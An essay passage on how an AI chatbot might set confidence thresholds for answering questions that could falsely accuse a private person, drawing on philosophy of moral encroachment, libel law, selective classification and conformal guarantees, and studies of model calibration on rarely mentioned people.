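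The lecture notes give another reason why criminal courts can be strict. When a civil court refuses compensation, the injured person bears the loss, so one side loses whatever the court decides. A criminal court, however, can decline to punish anyone. The chatbot can similarly abstain, although the landlord still has to choose a tenant.

Kaplan's method can give less protection to people with bad reputations, because a false report of a second conviction may do less harm to a man who already has one. If h is 5 for him, the full-cost threshold is 0.79, and the chatbot may accuse him on evidence that would not be enough against Tarrowby. Kaplan approved of keeping a defendant's record from jurors, even though a juror calculating expected harm would want to know it. A provider could avoid the problem by setting one value of h for all allegations of crime, but the chatbot would then abstain more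 often than it would under Kaplan's method.

### Moral stakes and the evidence for a belief

Some philosophers hold that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs, a view known as moral encroachment. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, imagines a club with 500 guests, of whom five are black, and 50 staff, all of whom are black. A member sees a well-dressed black man and concludes that he is staff. She has a 91% chance of being right, which would be enough for most people to accept a forecast of rain. Basu still thinks her belief is unjustified, because it could wrong the man as well as be false, in a place with a history of excluding people like him.

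A higher w captures only part of this objection, because w applies only to false answers and Basu holds that the member wrongs the man even if he does work there. In the threshold formula, that wrong belongs with c, the harm that a correct answer does. Basu also doubts that any increase in the odds would remove the objection.

Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* offers a test that fits the landlord's question more closely. The test compares the best action given the actual evidence with the best action if the claim were certain. If the two differ, the evidence is not good enough to take the claim for granted. The comparison must count harm to other people, even if the person deciding doesn't care about it. At 80% confidence, abstaining is best for the landlord and Tarrowby together, but answering would be best if the claim were certain, so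 the claim fails. At 95%, answering is best either way, so the claim passes. With equal weights, Bolinger's test gives the full-cost threshold.

But Bolinger treats this test as necessary, not sufficient, and also requires evidence strong enough to rule out the obvious ways of being wrong. In one example, an event sold 25 tickets and drew 500 people. Any spectator is 95% likely to have got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to fine Alfred merely because he was there. Suppose the chatbot is 95% sure about Tarrowby because 95% of the men who lived in his former hostel had records. That passes a threshold of 0.93, but the evidence is about the hostel's residents in general. A matching court record would be better evidence even at the same probability. Bolinger also argues that such generalisations repeatedly expose the same people to mistakes. If every landlord in town turned Tarrowby away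 for the same bad reason, h would be larger than the loss of one flat.

In *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, Fritz accepts that the moral stakes of an action can raise the standard for a belief but denies that the moral badness of the belief itself can. In one example, Ava and César each half-remember parking legally. Ava risks a written warning, while César has heard that a homicidal traffic officer will kill five people if he finds the car parked illegally. César needs better evidence because he will rely on the belief in deciding whether to move the car. By contrast, if a demon promised a million dollars to charity in return for believing that the number of stars is even, the offer would be no reason to think the number is even. Fritz argues that views like Basu's can't properly connect the badness of a belief to its chance of being false.

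Other critics reject more of the theory. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner*, a 2020 episode of the podcast Journal Entries, the philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because they rest on statistical mistakes, not because they are immoral. Bratu's *How (Not) To Wrong Others with Our Thoughts* raises a liberal objection to the idea that a belief alone can wrong anyone.

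The landlord's question can be handled without settling this dispute. A chatbot's answer is an action with foreseeable effects on Tarrowby, so Fritz's narrower version is enough to justify a higher standard for giving it. Even someone who thinks belief should follow the evidence alone can demand more evidence before passing on an accusation. But none of this determines how far above 1 w should be. Basu also recognises that refusing to believe someone can wrong them, as when a woman reports a sexual assault, so a rule that always favours silence may harm a different absent person.

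### Less weight: breathing space for errors

A threshold that suppresses false accusations also suppresses true ones. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that free debate inevitably contains errors and needs "breathing space". According to MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, the court feared that ruinous damages would lead people to hold back any statement that might be found libellous, including true ones. Radford, in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, quotes Justice O'Connor's observation that in some libel cases nobody can establish whether the statement was true. If the plaintiff has to prove it false, some false statements will go unpunished, because doubt favours the speaker, whereas in a criminal trial it favours the accused.

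Lawfare published an argument that the strongest case for constitutional protection of AI output rests on listeners' interest in receiving information, whatever rights the companies may have. The threshold formula already includes the landlord's share of that interest, in b and a, so discounting Tarrowby's harm for the same reason would count the interest twice.

A benefit to people other than the landlord would be a new consideration. Suppose the question concerns a candidate for mayor, and a correct answer is worth another 5 points to the voters. Adding 5 to b lowers the full-cost threshold from 0.93 to 0.76, about as much as reducing w to 0.21 would. An operator can therefore allow for public debate while still counting the candidate's harm in full. Tarrowby is not a candidate, so his threshold does not change.

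The case for discounting harm is stronger for the damages a provider pays. In Shavell's model, customers pay for each purchase and lawsuits have no administrative costs, but a chatbot subscription usually has no separate price for a risky answer. If the provider receives only a tenth of what an answer is worth to the landlord but pays for all of Tarrowby's harm, it will abstain unless it is 99.3% sure. Making it pay for only a tenth of the harm would bring the threshold back to 93%, but Tarrowby would then recover only 2 of his 20 points of harm. Charging landlords separately for background checks would solve the problem without reducing his compensation.

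Legal costs also push the threshold up. *“Large Libel Models” Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, an article on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, warns that companies will have to defend even weak claims at great expense and that juries may blame them for unavoidable errors. If each false report costs the provider 20 points in damages and another 20 in legal fees, it will behave as if w were 2. The article predicts that companies would restrict answers that name real people, and that small competitors would suffer most. An AI may also be unable to tell a public official from a private person, so precautions meant for people like Tarrowby could weaken its answers about politicians. But the article also quotes Justice White's remark that other businesses must pay for the damage they cause.

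Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, propose breathing space for AI falsehoods if providers warn users how common such errors are and keep search records for a limited time, so that people can prove the harm to their reputations. Providers that did both would count as distributors of information. Users who carelessly spread a false claim would be treated like incompetent or unscrupulous journalists. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) explains the comparison with distributors by pointing to bookstores and libraries.

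The duty to keep records would help Tarrowby, because it would raise the chance of a successful claim and so the share of h that the provider expects to pay. He would still need to suspect that a chatbot was the reason he didn't get the flat. The comparison with a bookstore is less convincing, because the victim of a defamatory book can sue its author, but when a model invents a conviction, there is no separate author to sue. Tarrowby can't sue the landlord for defamation instead if the landlord rejects him without repeating the claim to anyone.

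Much then depends on the warning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers the argument that an AI answer is only a first attempt, which the user should check. Similarly, the law protects reports to the police because the police are supposed to investigate. But many users will not investigate, especially when they have little at stake. A patient who reads a false malpractice claim about one doctor will choose another, and enough patients doing so can ruin the practice. A landlord with ten applicants also has little reason to check. The legal protections for reports and testimony tend to come with safeguards, such as punishment for deliberate lies or a hearing at which the accused can respond, and Tarrowby has neither. More reliable chatbots could make matters worse for him by giving landlords even less reason to check. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about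 AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, likewise expects courts to find it harder to assume that users don't take AI output as fact.

### Reporting a probability instead

A provider might try to avoid choosing w by reporting the probability and leaving the decision to the landlord. Philosophers of science have argued over the same idea since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that no scientific hypothesis is ever completely proved, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

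Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists only have to determine the probability, and that they decide whether it is high enough as members of society. He answered that announcing a probability of 80% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which requires its own value judgement. A critic can respond that someone may be 80% confident without accepting any hypothesis about the probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

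Rudner's answer is stronger against a provider, which must decide how much to test a number before landlords see it. If the provider publishes an 80% figure for Tarrowby without checking the chatbot's calibration on obscure people, it puts him at risk to save itself some work.

The reply is strongest when the person who receives the probability also bears the consequences, as a patient does with a diagnosis. Letting the landlord decide in effect sets w to whatever weight he gives Tarrowby's interests, which may be zero.

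Reporting a probability can even do harm in cases where the threshold would have blocked a flat answer. Suppose the chatbot reports a 30% chance that Tarrowby has a record. Any threshold above 50% would have kept it from stating that he has one. But a landlord with nine other good applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting him, so a 30% chance is reason enough to do it. If 100 such landlords each reject a different applicant because of a well-calibrated 30% report, about 70 of the people rejected have no record.

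Reporting the probability makes more sense when the recipient has to consider the absent person. A judge who hears that a fingerprint match is 80% likely to be correct must still apply the standard of proof, and the accused can challenge the figure in court. But the landlord can act on an 80% figure without telling Tarrowby about it.

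## Estimating a threshold from data: error rate, coverage and guarantees

The threshold formula needs a value for h, but people who agree on how much weight Tarrowby's harm deserves may still disagree about its size. An operator can count wrong answers without knowing how many points a lost flat is worth, so many engineers choose an acceptable error rate and set the threshold to meet it.

### Three ways to state the goal

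An operator can cap selective risk and answer as many questions as possible under the cap, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues credit both goals to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. They proved that both lead to the same kind of cut-off as Chow's goal of minimising total cost.

Suppose the error rate is capped at 10%, and let r be the chance that the best answer to a question is wrong. An answer with r = 5% is safer than the cap requires, so it adds 0.05 to an allowance for errors, while an answer with r = 20% uses up 0.10. The average r of the answers given stays within the cap as long as the allowance doesn't fall below zero. To answer as many questions as possible, the system should give every answer that adds to the allowance, then give the others in order of increasing r until the allowance runs out. This is the same as using a cut-off on r.

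In the earlier example of 100 questions, the chatbot has 95% confidence in 40 answers, 80% in another 30 and 50% in the last 30. The 40 safest answers add 40 × 0.05 = 2 to the allowance. Each answer at 80% confidence uses 0.1 of it, so the chatbot can give 20 of them. It then answers 60 questions and gets 6 wrong, 2 of the 40 and 4 of the 20, for an error rate of exactly 10%. The 30 answers at 80% are equally risky, so it can pick the 20 at random. Franc and colleagues include this random choice in their rule, but it rarely matters when scores are graded finely enough that few questions tie.

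Setting a minimum coverage is simpler. The system answers questions from lowest to highest risk until it reaches the required share, so a minimum of 60% selects the same 60 answers.

### The harm that a cap implies

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a cap because meaningful costs are often hard to state. Their example is an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. A cap is also easier to audit, because an inspector can check a sample of the chatbot's answers and count the errors without deciding what a home is worth.

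But a cap still puts a price on harm. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, derived an explicit relation between the cap and the cost of abstaining in Chow's rule. The same can be done for harm to an absent person by solving the threshold formula for w·h, the harm that the rule counts. If t is the threshold,

w·h = (t(b + u) + a − u)/(1 − t).

With the landlord's values (b = 1, u = 1, a = 0.5), a threshold of 80% gives w·h = 5.5. An operator who chooses the 10% cap therefore treats a false accusation as a harm to Tarrowby of 5.5 points, about a quarter of the 20 assumed so far.

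Readers can easily misjudge this tradeoff if they confuse the threshold, which sets the minimum confidence for each answer, with selective risk, which is the average error rate across the answers given. The table shows that a 93% threshold is not equivalent to a 7% cap on errors.

| Rule | Answers given out of 100 | Selective risk | Confidence in the least certain answer | Implied w·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
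| Threshold of 93% | 40 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| Cap of 7% | 46 | 7% | 80% | 5.5 |
| Cap of 10% | 60 | 10% | 80% | 5.5 |
| Cap of 14% | 75 | 14% | 50% | 1 |

The 7% cap lets through about six answers at 80% confidence that the full-cost threshold would block. With a 14% cap, the chatbot gives answers that are about as likely to be wrong as right.

The implied harm also depends on what else people ask. Suppose users send another 100 questions, all about celebrities, which the chatbot answers with 99% confidence. Under the 10% cap, these add 100 × 0.09 = 9 to the allowance, so the chatbot can guess more often about private people. It can now give all 30 answers at 80% and 20 of the coin tosses, and still get only 19 of 190 answers wrong. The implied harm drops from 5.5 to 1, although nothing about Tarrowby has changed.

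A minimum coverage has the opposite weakness. If the extra 100 questions are all coin tosses, a 60% minimum forces the chatbot to answer 120 of the 200, including 50 coin tosses, and its selective risk rises from 10% to 27.5%. A threshold based on costs stays the same in both cases. An operator who prefers a cap can reduce the problem by applying it only to accusations, so that easy questions on other subjects don't count towards it.

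Some caps on the error rate also can't be met. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports error rates for two language models, Qwen and Jais, as they answer fewer questions. Qwen got 43.9% of the English questions wrong when it answered all of them and 9.8% wrong when it answered only the fifth it was most confident about. On the Arabic questions, the same restriction reduced its error rate only from 57.0% to 35.4%. Jais still got 44.8% wrong in English and 54.3% in Arabic at that coverage. A 10% cap would leave Qwen answering about one English question in five, and no reported level of coverage would meet it in Arabic. The Arabic and English questions came from different tests, so the gap isn't purely an effect of language.

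### Guarantees from labelled examples

An operator doesn't know the true error rate, only the number of errors in a sample of questions with known answers. A chatbot that makes no mistakes in ten answers could easily have a true error rate of 20%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes a target error rate, a set of labelled examples and an acceptable chance δ that the true error rate will exceed the target. It sorts the examples by the model's confidence and tries a cut-off in the middle. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate from the errors above that cut-off. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one. The confidence scores only have to rank answers usefully, so they don't need to be the calibrated probabilities that Chow's rule assumes.

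The upper bound comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is b, the chance of seeing no errors in m independent answers is (1 − b)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives

m = ln δ / ln(1 − b).

To show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%, a sample needs 59 answers with no errors. For a 1% target, it needs 299. If the sample contains one error, the required sizes rise to 93 and 473. When there are no errors, the common "rule of three" approximates the upper bound on the error rate by dividing 3 by the number of answers.

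These numbers include only the questions the chatbot answers. If it answers 40% of what it is asked, an operator needs roughly 750 labelled questions to collect 299 answers. The chatbot's error rate must also be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 4%, it has only a 9% chance of giving 59 answers without a mistake.

Trying several cut-offs and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen cut-off passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ by the number of steps in the search. A search through 1,000 examples takes ten steps, so each test must reach 99.5% confidence, and meeting the 1% target takes 528 error-free answers instead of 299.

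A test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The threshold was set using about 5,000 labelled images, with a target error rate of at most 1% at 99.9% confidence. On about 5,000 other images, the classifier answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

The guarantee covers the average, so it does not show that the least certain answers meet the full-cost threshold. To check this, an operator must label answers just above the cut-off. Showing that fewer than 7% of these are wrong would take 42 answers from that narrow band with no errors. If the true error rate there were 5%, the chance that all 42 would be correct is only 12%.

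### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction obtains a guarantee by ranking a new case among labelled ones. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method. Given 99 labelled questions, the method scores how badly each correct answer fits the model's predictions and uses the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new question, it keeps every possible answer that scores no higher. The correct answer's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the kept answers include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

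For the landlord, the set might contain both "has a record" and "has no record", which would not help him. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) adapts the idea to abstention. The model answers a question several times and rates how similar its answers are. A conformal procedure then determines when the model abstains, so that the rate of false answers stays below a chosen limit.

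This kind of method limits the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this differs from the error rate among the answers given. A chatbot that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong makes errors on 5% of the questions but in 50% of its answers. A landlord who has just received an answer needs to know the 50% figure. People in Tarrowby's position have more reason to care about the 5%, because the total harm to them depends on how many false accusations the chatbot makes, not on how many true answers it gives.

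Errors per question are also easier to control. Loosening the cut-off can only add errors, so the rate per question never falls. Selective risk can rise or fall, since each additional correct answer lowers it. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which an earlier method misses its target for this reason. That method scans all the cut-offs and keeps the loosest one that looks acceptable on the labelled data, so it can choose one that passed by luck. Wang and colleagues start from a cut-off shown to be safe and loosen it by a limited number of places. They also point out that a small failure in the bound matters more when coverage is low. If the system answers a tenth of questions, a slack of one percentage point in the bound can become ten points of selective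 risk.

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability: the labelled and new questions are equally likely to appear in any order. An operator who calibrates on questions about famous people and then receives questions about private tenants breaks this assumption, and tests on rarely mentioned people show that models' confidence is often less reliable for them. The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as correct. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this problem for systems that turn questions into database queries. If the labeller checks claims about Tarrowby against a news story about his namesake, a false accusation is recorded as a correct answer, and adding more examples labelled the same way won't reveal the error.

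### Training data and the threshold

Labelled examples also teach a system what to answer. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) proved how the number of training examples must grow with the threshold t for yes-or-no questions with error-free labels. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores K = 1/(1 − t) points less. K is 4 at a threshold of 75%, 10 at 90% and 14.7 at the landlord's full-cost threshold.

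At thresholds up to 50%, being able to abstain doesn't improve the best achievable worst-case result. Above that, the benefit depends on what the system is learning. For arbitrary facts, where knowing one doesn't help with the next, abstention reduces the shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of exactly K/2, which is 2 at a threshold of 75% and 5 at 90%. If the chatbot never saw Tarrowby's record in training and both answers are equally likely, then at the full-cost threshold guessing falls 7.3 points short of a perfect score on average, while abstaining falls 1 point short. With abstention, the remaining shortfall depends on how many questions concern unseen facts, and raising the threshold doesn't increase it.

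Abstention helps much less when the exceptions are rare. If a system knows that only a few of many people have records, it will usually be right to assume that a person has none, and with enough examples the option to abstain reduces the shortfall by less than half. The same problem arises when a system learns a range, such as the temperatures at which a vaccine remains usable, because a narrow range could fall between any two examples. Jiang showed that the number of examples required then grows in proportion to K, so raising the threshold from 90% to 99% multiplies that number by about ten. The number does not grow this way when the system learns a single cut-off, such as the temperature above which the vaccine spoils, because it has to abstain only between the nearest examples on either side.

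These results describe the best possible learner in the worst case, up to constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many documents a chatbot needs. But they show that a stricter threshold sometimes requires much more data and sometimes only more abstention.

### Groups that a single threshold fails

Chow's rule uses one threshold for every class, which is optimal if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The tests used remote-sensing images.

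In the chatbot example, 12 of the 30 answers at 80% confidence were about people like Tarrowby, and only 6 of those 12 were correct. With a penalty of 3 points per error, a single threshold of 75% releases all 30 answers and gives a total score of 38. If the operator keeps 75% for well-known people but requires 90% stated confidence for obscure ones, the chatbot withholds those 12 answers. It loses 6 points from correct answers but avoids 18 points in penalties, so its score rises to 50. Correcting the probabilities for each group would achieve the same thing with one threshold, provided that the penalty for an error is the same in both groups.

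Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that raising a single threshold can widen the accuracy gap between groups. They tested classifiers on five image and text datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

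Abstaining on doubtful cases raised average accuracy on all five tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. The model's wrong answers for that group were often confident, so a higher threshold removed correct answers faster than mistakes. If a chatbot has learned to associate Tarrowby's old hostel with crime, its false accusations may also be among its most confident answers.

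Jones and colleagues had better results when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstention then improved accuracy in each group. This training requires group labels, however, and an operator may not know in advance which groups matter.

Later work found that the choice of confidence score also matters. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. On photographs of birds against matching or mismatching backgrounds, they set a threshold meant to let the models answer 80% of images. When they measured confidence by the gap between the scores of the two best-matching classes, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using only the best match's score narrowed the shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised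 overall error by about 2 points. On a second set of images, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points.

Low coverage mainly hurts people who want answers. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that confidence-based abstention affects small groups unevenly. For Tarrowby, the error rate among answers about people like him matters more than coverage, unless landlords take an abstention as a hint that he has a record.

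Setting a separate threshold for each group requires a lot of data. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a 10% cap on errors for three small language models answering school science questions. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions after calibration, a single threshold exceeded the cap in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds by difficulty, dividing the allowed chance of failure among the groups. On the original mix, two of the models never exceeded the cap in 500 trials. Their coverage fell from 85% and 70% to about 48% each, and only about 2% of their answers were wrong, so the method was far stricter than the cap required. On a harder set of questions, the same two models either abstained completely or still exceeded the cap in some group.

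Even without a change in the mix, the single threshold broke the cap in 9% to 11% of trials, rather than the 5% the method should have allowed. Salem and colleagues blame the small number of calibration examples. Another possible cause is that they tried 100 cut-offs without the correction that Geifman and El-Yaniv use for repeated testing.

Dividing the chance of failure among groups requires many test answers when targets are strict. To show an error rate below 1% in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence in all ten results together, an operator needs 528 error-free answers per group, or 5,280 in total. For people who appear on only a few web pages, there may not be that many questions with known answers.

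### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

Some questions have no correct answer. If the landlord asks why Tarrowby was released from prison early, and Tarrowby has never been in prison, any direct answer repeats a false accusation.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one confidence score can catch both wrong answers and questions the model shouldn't answer. Wagner gave five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, 240 or 300 questions each, half of them unanswerable. The models' confidence in their answers separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. But much of that success came from the questions' wording, since a classifier that saw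 only the words did nearly as well.

Wagner then set two limits that both had to hold at once with 90% confidence. The model could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones it would get wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a policy with separate thresholds for answerability and confidence met both limits while giving 75% of the correct answers the model could have given. A confidence threshold alone gave 31%. A single score combining both signals gave 81%, but it can't show which kind of failure the risk comes from.

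These percentages rest on 16 questions that the model could answer correctly, so they represent 12, 5 and 13 answers. The limit on wrong answers is very loose, but with only about 20 such questions available for certification, Wagner couldn't certify a stricter one. Another model failed because it answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, which put the upper bound at 16%, just above the limit.

False premises were harder to detect in real questions that people had posted on Reddit. The models' confidence was little better than chance at telling false premises from sound ones. Given a random pair of questions, one with a false premise and one with a sound premise, the internal probe ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. In Wagner's further test of the 8-billion-parameter model, the model never challenged a false premise under an ordinary prompt. When told to look for false assumptions,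 it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Giving that instruction only when the probe signalled a problem reduced those rates to 42% and 14%.

Certification was also unreliable on these questions. With a threshold on the probe's score, the same model answered none of 77 questions with false premises, which gives an upper bound of 3.8% by the same calculation as before. On a fresh sample it answered 7 of 91, or 7.7%. This was twice the earlier bound, though still within the 15% limit set in advance.

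## Tests of model confidence on rarely mentioned people and things

Operators who test a chatbot on questions with known answers mostly ask about well-known people, because those answers are easy to check. Edmund Tarrowby is a rare entity, a person, organisation or thing that rarely appears in a model's training data. A 93% threshold protects him only if answers given with 93% confidence are right as often about him as about a film star. Theory predicts that models make more mistakes about rare entities, and several recent tests suggest that their confidence doesn't fall enough to reflect this.

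### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a language model states falsehoods after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word. In their example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species not yet on her list is about 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training data are of birthdays that appear only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays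 the model never saw. The model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

Let s be the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and let E be the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Let δ measure how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. With a probability of at least 99%,

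error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers (E). If 20% of the training examples give a birthday that appears only once (s) and the model's calibration error (δ) is zero, the lower limit on its error rate is 18.9% with a billion training examples but only 7.7% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also showed that a suitable learning method can keep the error rate to about s, so with enough data the lower limit can't be much higher than s.

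In their proof, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a fact-checker that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. They show that, apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice the checker's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. No checker can tell a person's birthday from a wrong date if the birthday wasn't in the training data, so the model must also make mistakes when it writes.

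The theorem assumes that each answer is random, is unrelated to the others, and can be written in only one way, and that the training data contain no errors. It also gives only a minimum error rate. Book and article titles tend to appear many times in training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse at storing titles than a database is.

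A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, because "I don't know" is a valid response under the theorem. But a model that abstains on every unseen birthday gives that response more often than it appears in the training text, which makes δ large and the limit uninformative. The limit therefore applies to a model that imitates its training text faithfully. Later training can teach it to abstain, and models also abstain more when the prompt states a higher penalty for errors.

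The theorem gives no useful minimum for the landlord's yes-or-no question. There is only one wrong answer, so 2/E equals 2 and the minimum is below zero. Convictions are also less random than birthdays, since most people have none. The theorem is more relevant to details with many possible values, such as Tarrowby's date of birth or the year of a conviction.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys other reasons models lose rare facts. A fact that appears in few documents causes few adjustments to the model, and later training on common material can overwrite them. Models also split unusual names into several fragments, which makes the names harder to learn. When a model lacks a specific fact, it can still do well in training by predicting whatever is typical. In the survey's example, it might predict that someone born in eighteenth-century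 France was a peasant. A chatbot that has no information about Tarrowby might similarly describe a typical person with his name or address.

### How models recognise a name

Researchers studying the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, found a group of signals that lead it to respond that it can't answer. These signals are active by default when a user asks something, but familiar names suppress them and unfamiliar names strengthen them. The model correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it apologised when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated a separate group of signals, which normally respond to familiar names, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

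The mechanism can fail because it responds to the name rather than to the fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name seems to have been familiar enough to weaken the model's default refusal, although the model lacked the answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, it replied that it didn't know.

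These experiments give only a partial explanation. The researchers had to change the signals by large amounts to see an effect, and activating the signals for an unfamiliar name did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. But if other models work similarly, a complete stranger may be safer than someone a model half-recognises. Tarrowby could be at more risk if a footballer has the same name, because the name would look familiar.

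Models don't always err toward the more famous name, however. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between two scientists. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those the models got wrong, depending on the model and its settings. If models simply tended to pick famous names, the second figure should have been above 61%. The models may have learned enough about the more famous scientist to rule that person out.

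Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested whether 36 models recognised 4,685 people, organisations, products and other entities without web search. In each question, they gave a name and a short description, such as a job and field, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. Another model checked whether the response contained a specific, correct fact that was not in the question. The table shows the average share of models that passed this check.

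| Person or group | Share of models that recognised them |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 100% |
| Open-source software projects | 87% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Authors listed in the GPT-5 system card, a report on the model | 9% |
| Invented people | 2% or less |

If only about one model in eight recognises a mathematics medallist, very few are likely to recognise an ordinary tenant. The score doesn't distinguish the models that replied "unknown" from those that made up a biography, and only the made-up biographies could harm anyone. Li and Shi found that models' reports of their own knowledge reflected general patterns in their training text rather than what they knew. Asking a chatbot whether it knows Tarrowby is therefore a poor way to decide whether to trust its answer.

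In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to things that don't exist. They generated 62,411 plausible but invented terms and names of events, works and places, and checked that none appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, treated an invented concept as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33% of the time when asked what it meant.

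The landlord could make the same mistake more likely by asking "What was Tarrowby convicted of?" instead of "Does he have a record?". Overall rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 to 73% for Gemma 3. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so their low rates weren't purely due to better recognition. Jung and Gonen removed people's names from one of their sources, and none of their categories covers private individuals.

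### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

Tests with PopQA and Head-to-Tail, two question sets from 2023, showed that models are less accurate about less popular subjects. Lower accuracy alone doesn't necessarily harm Tarrowby, because a model whose confidence fell by the same amount would abstain. More recent tests compare accuracy with confidence.

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

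One set of tests varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Given a person's sex and current age, each model estimated their age at death and the chance that its estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the true probability did. They were 34.2% confident of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

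The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.04, against 0.15 for the other six. Newer models may therefore have less of this problem. But the question shows how narrow the range is, which is a cue that the task is hard. The landlord's question has no such cue and looks just as easy when it concerns Tarrowby as when it concerns a celebrity. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 responses that hedged with phrases like "I'm not sure", which were the closest thing to abstentions in their data.

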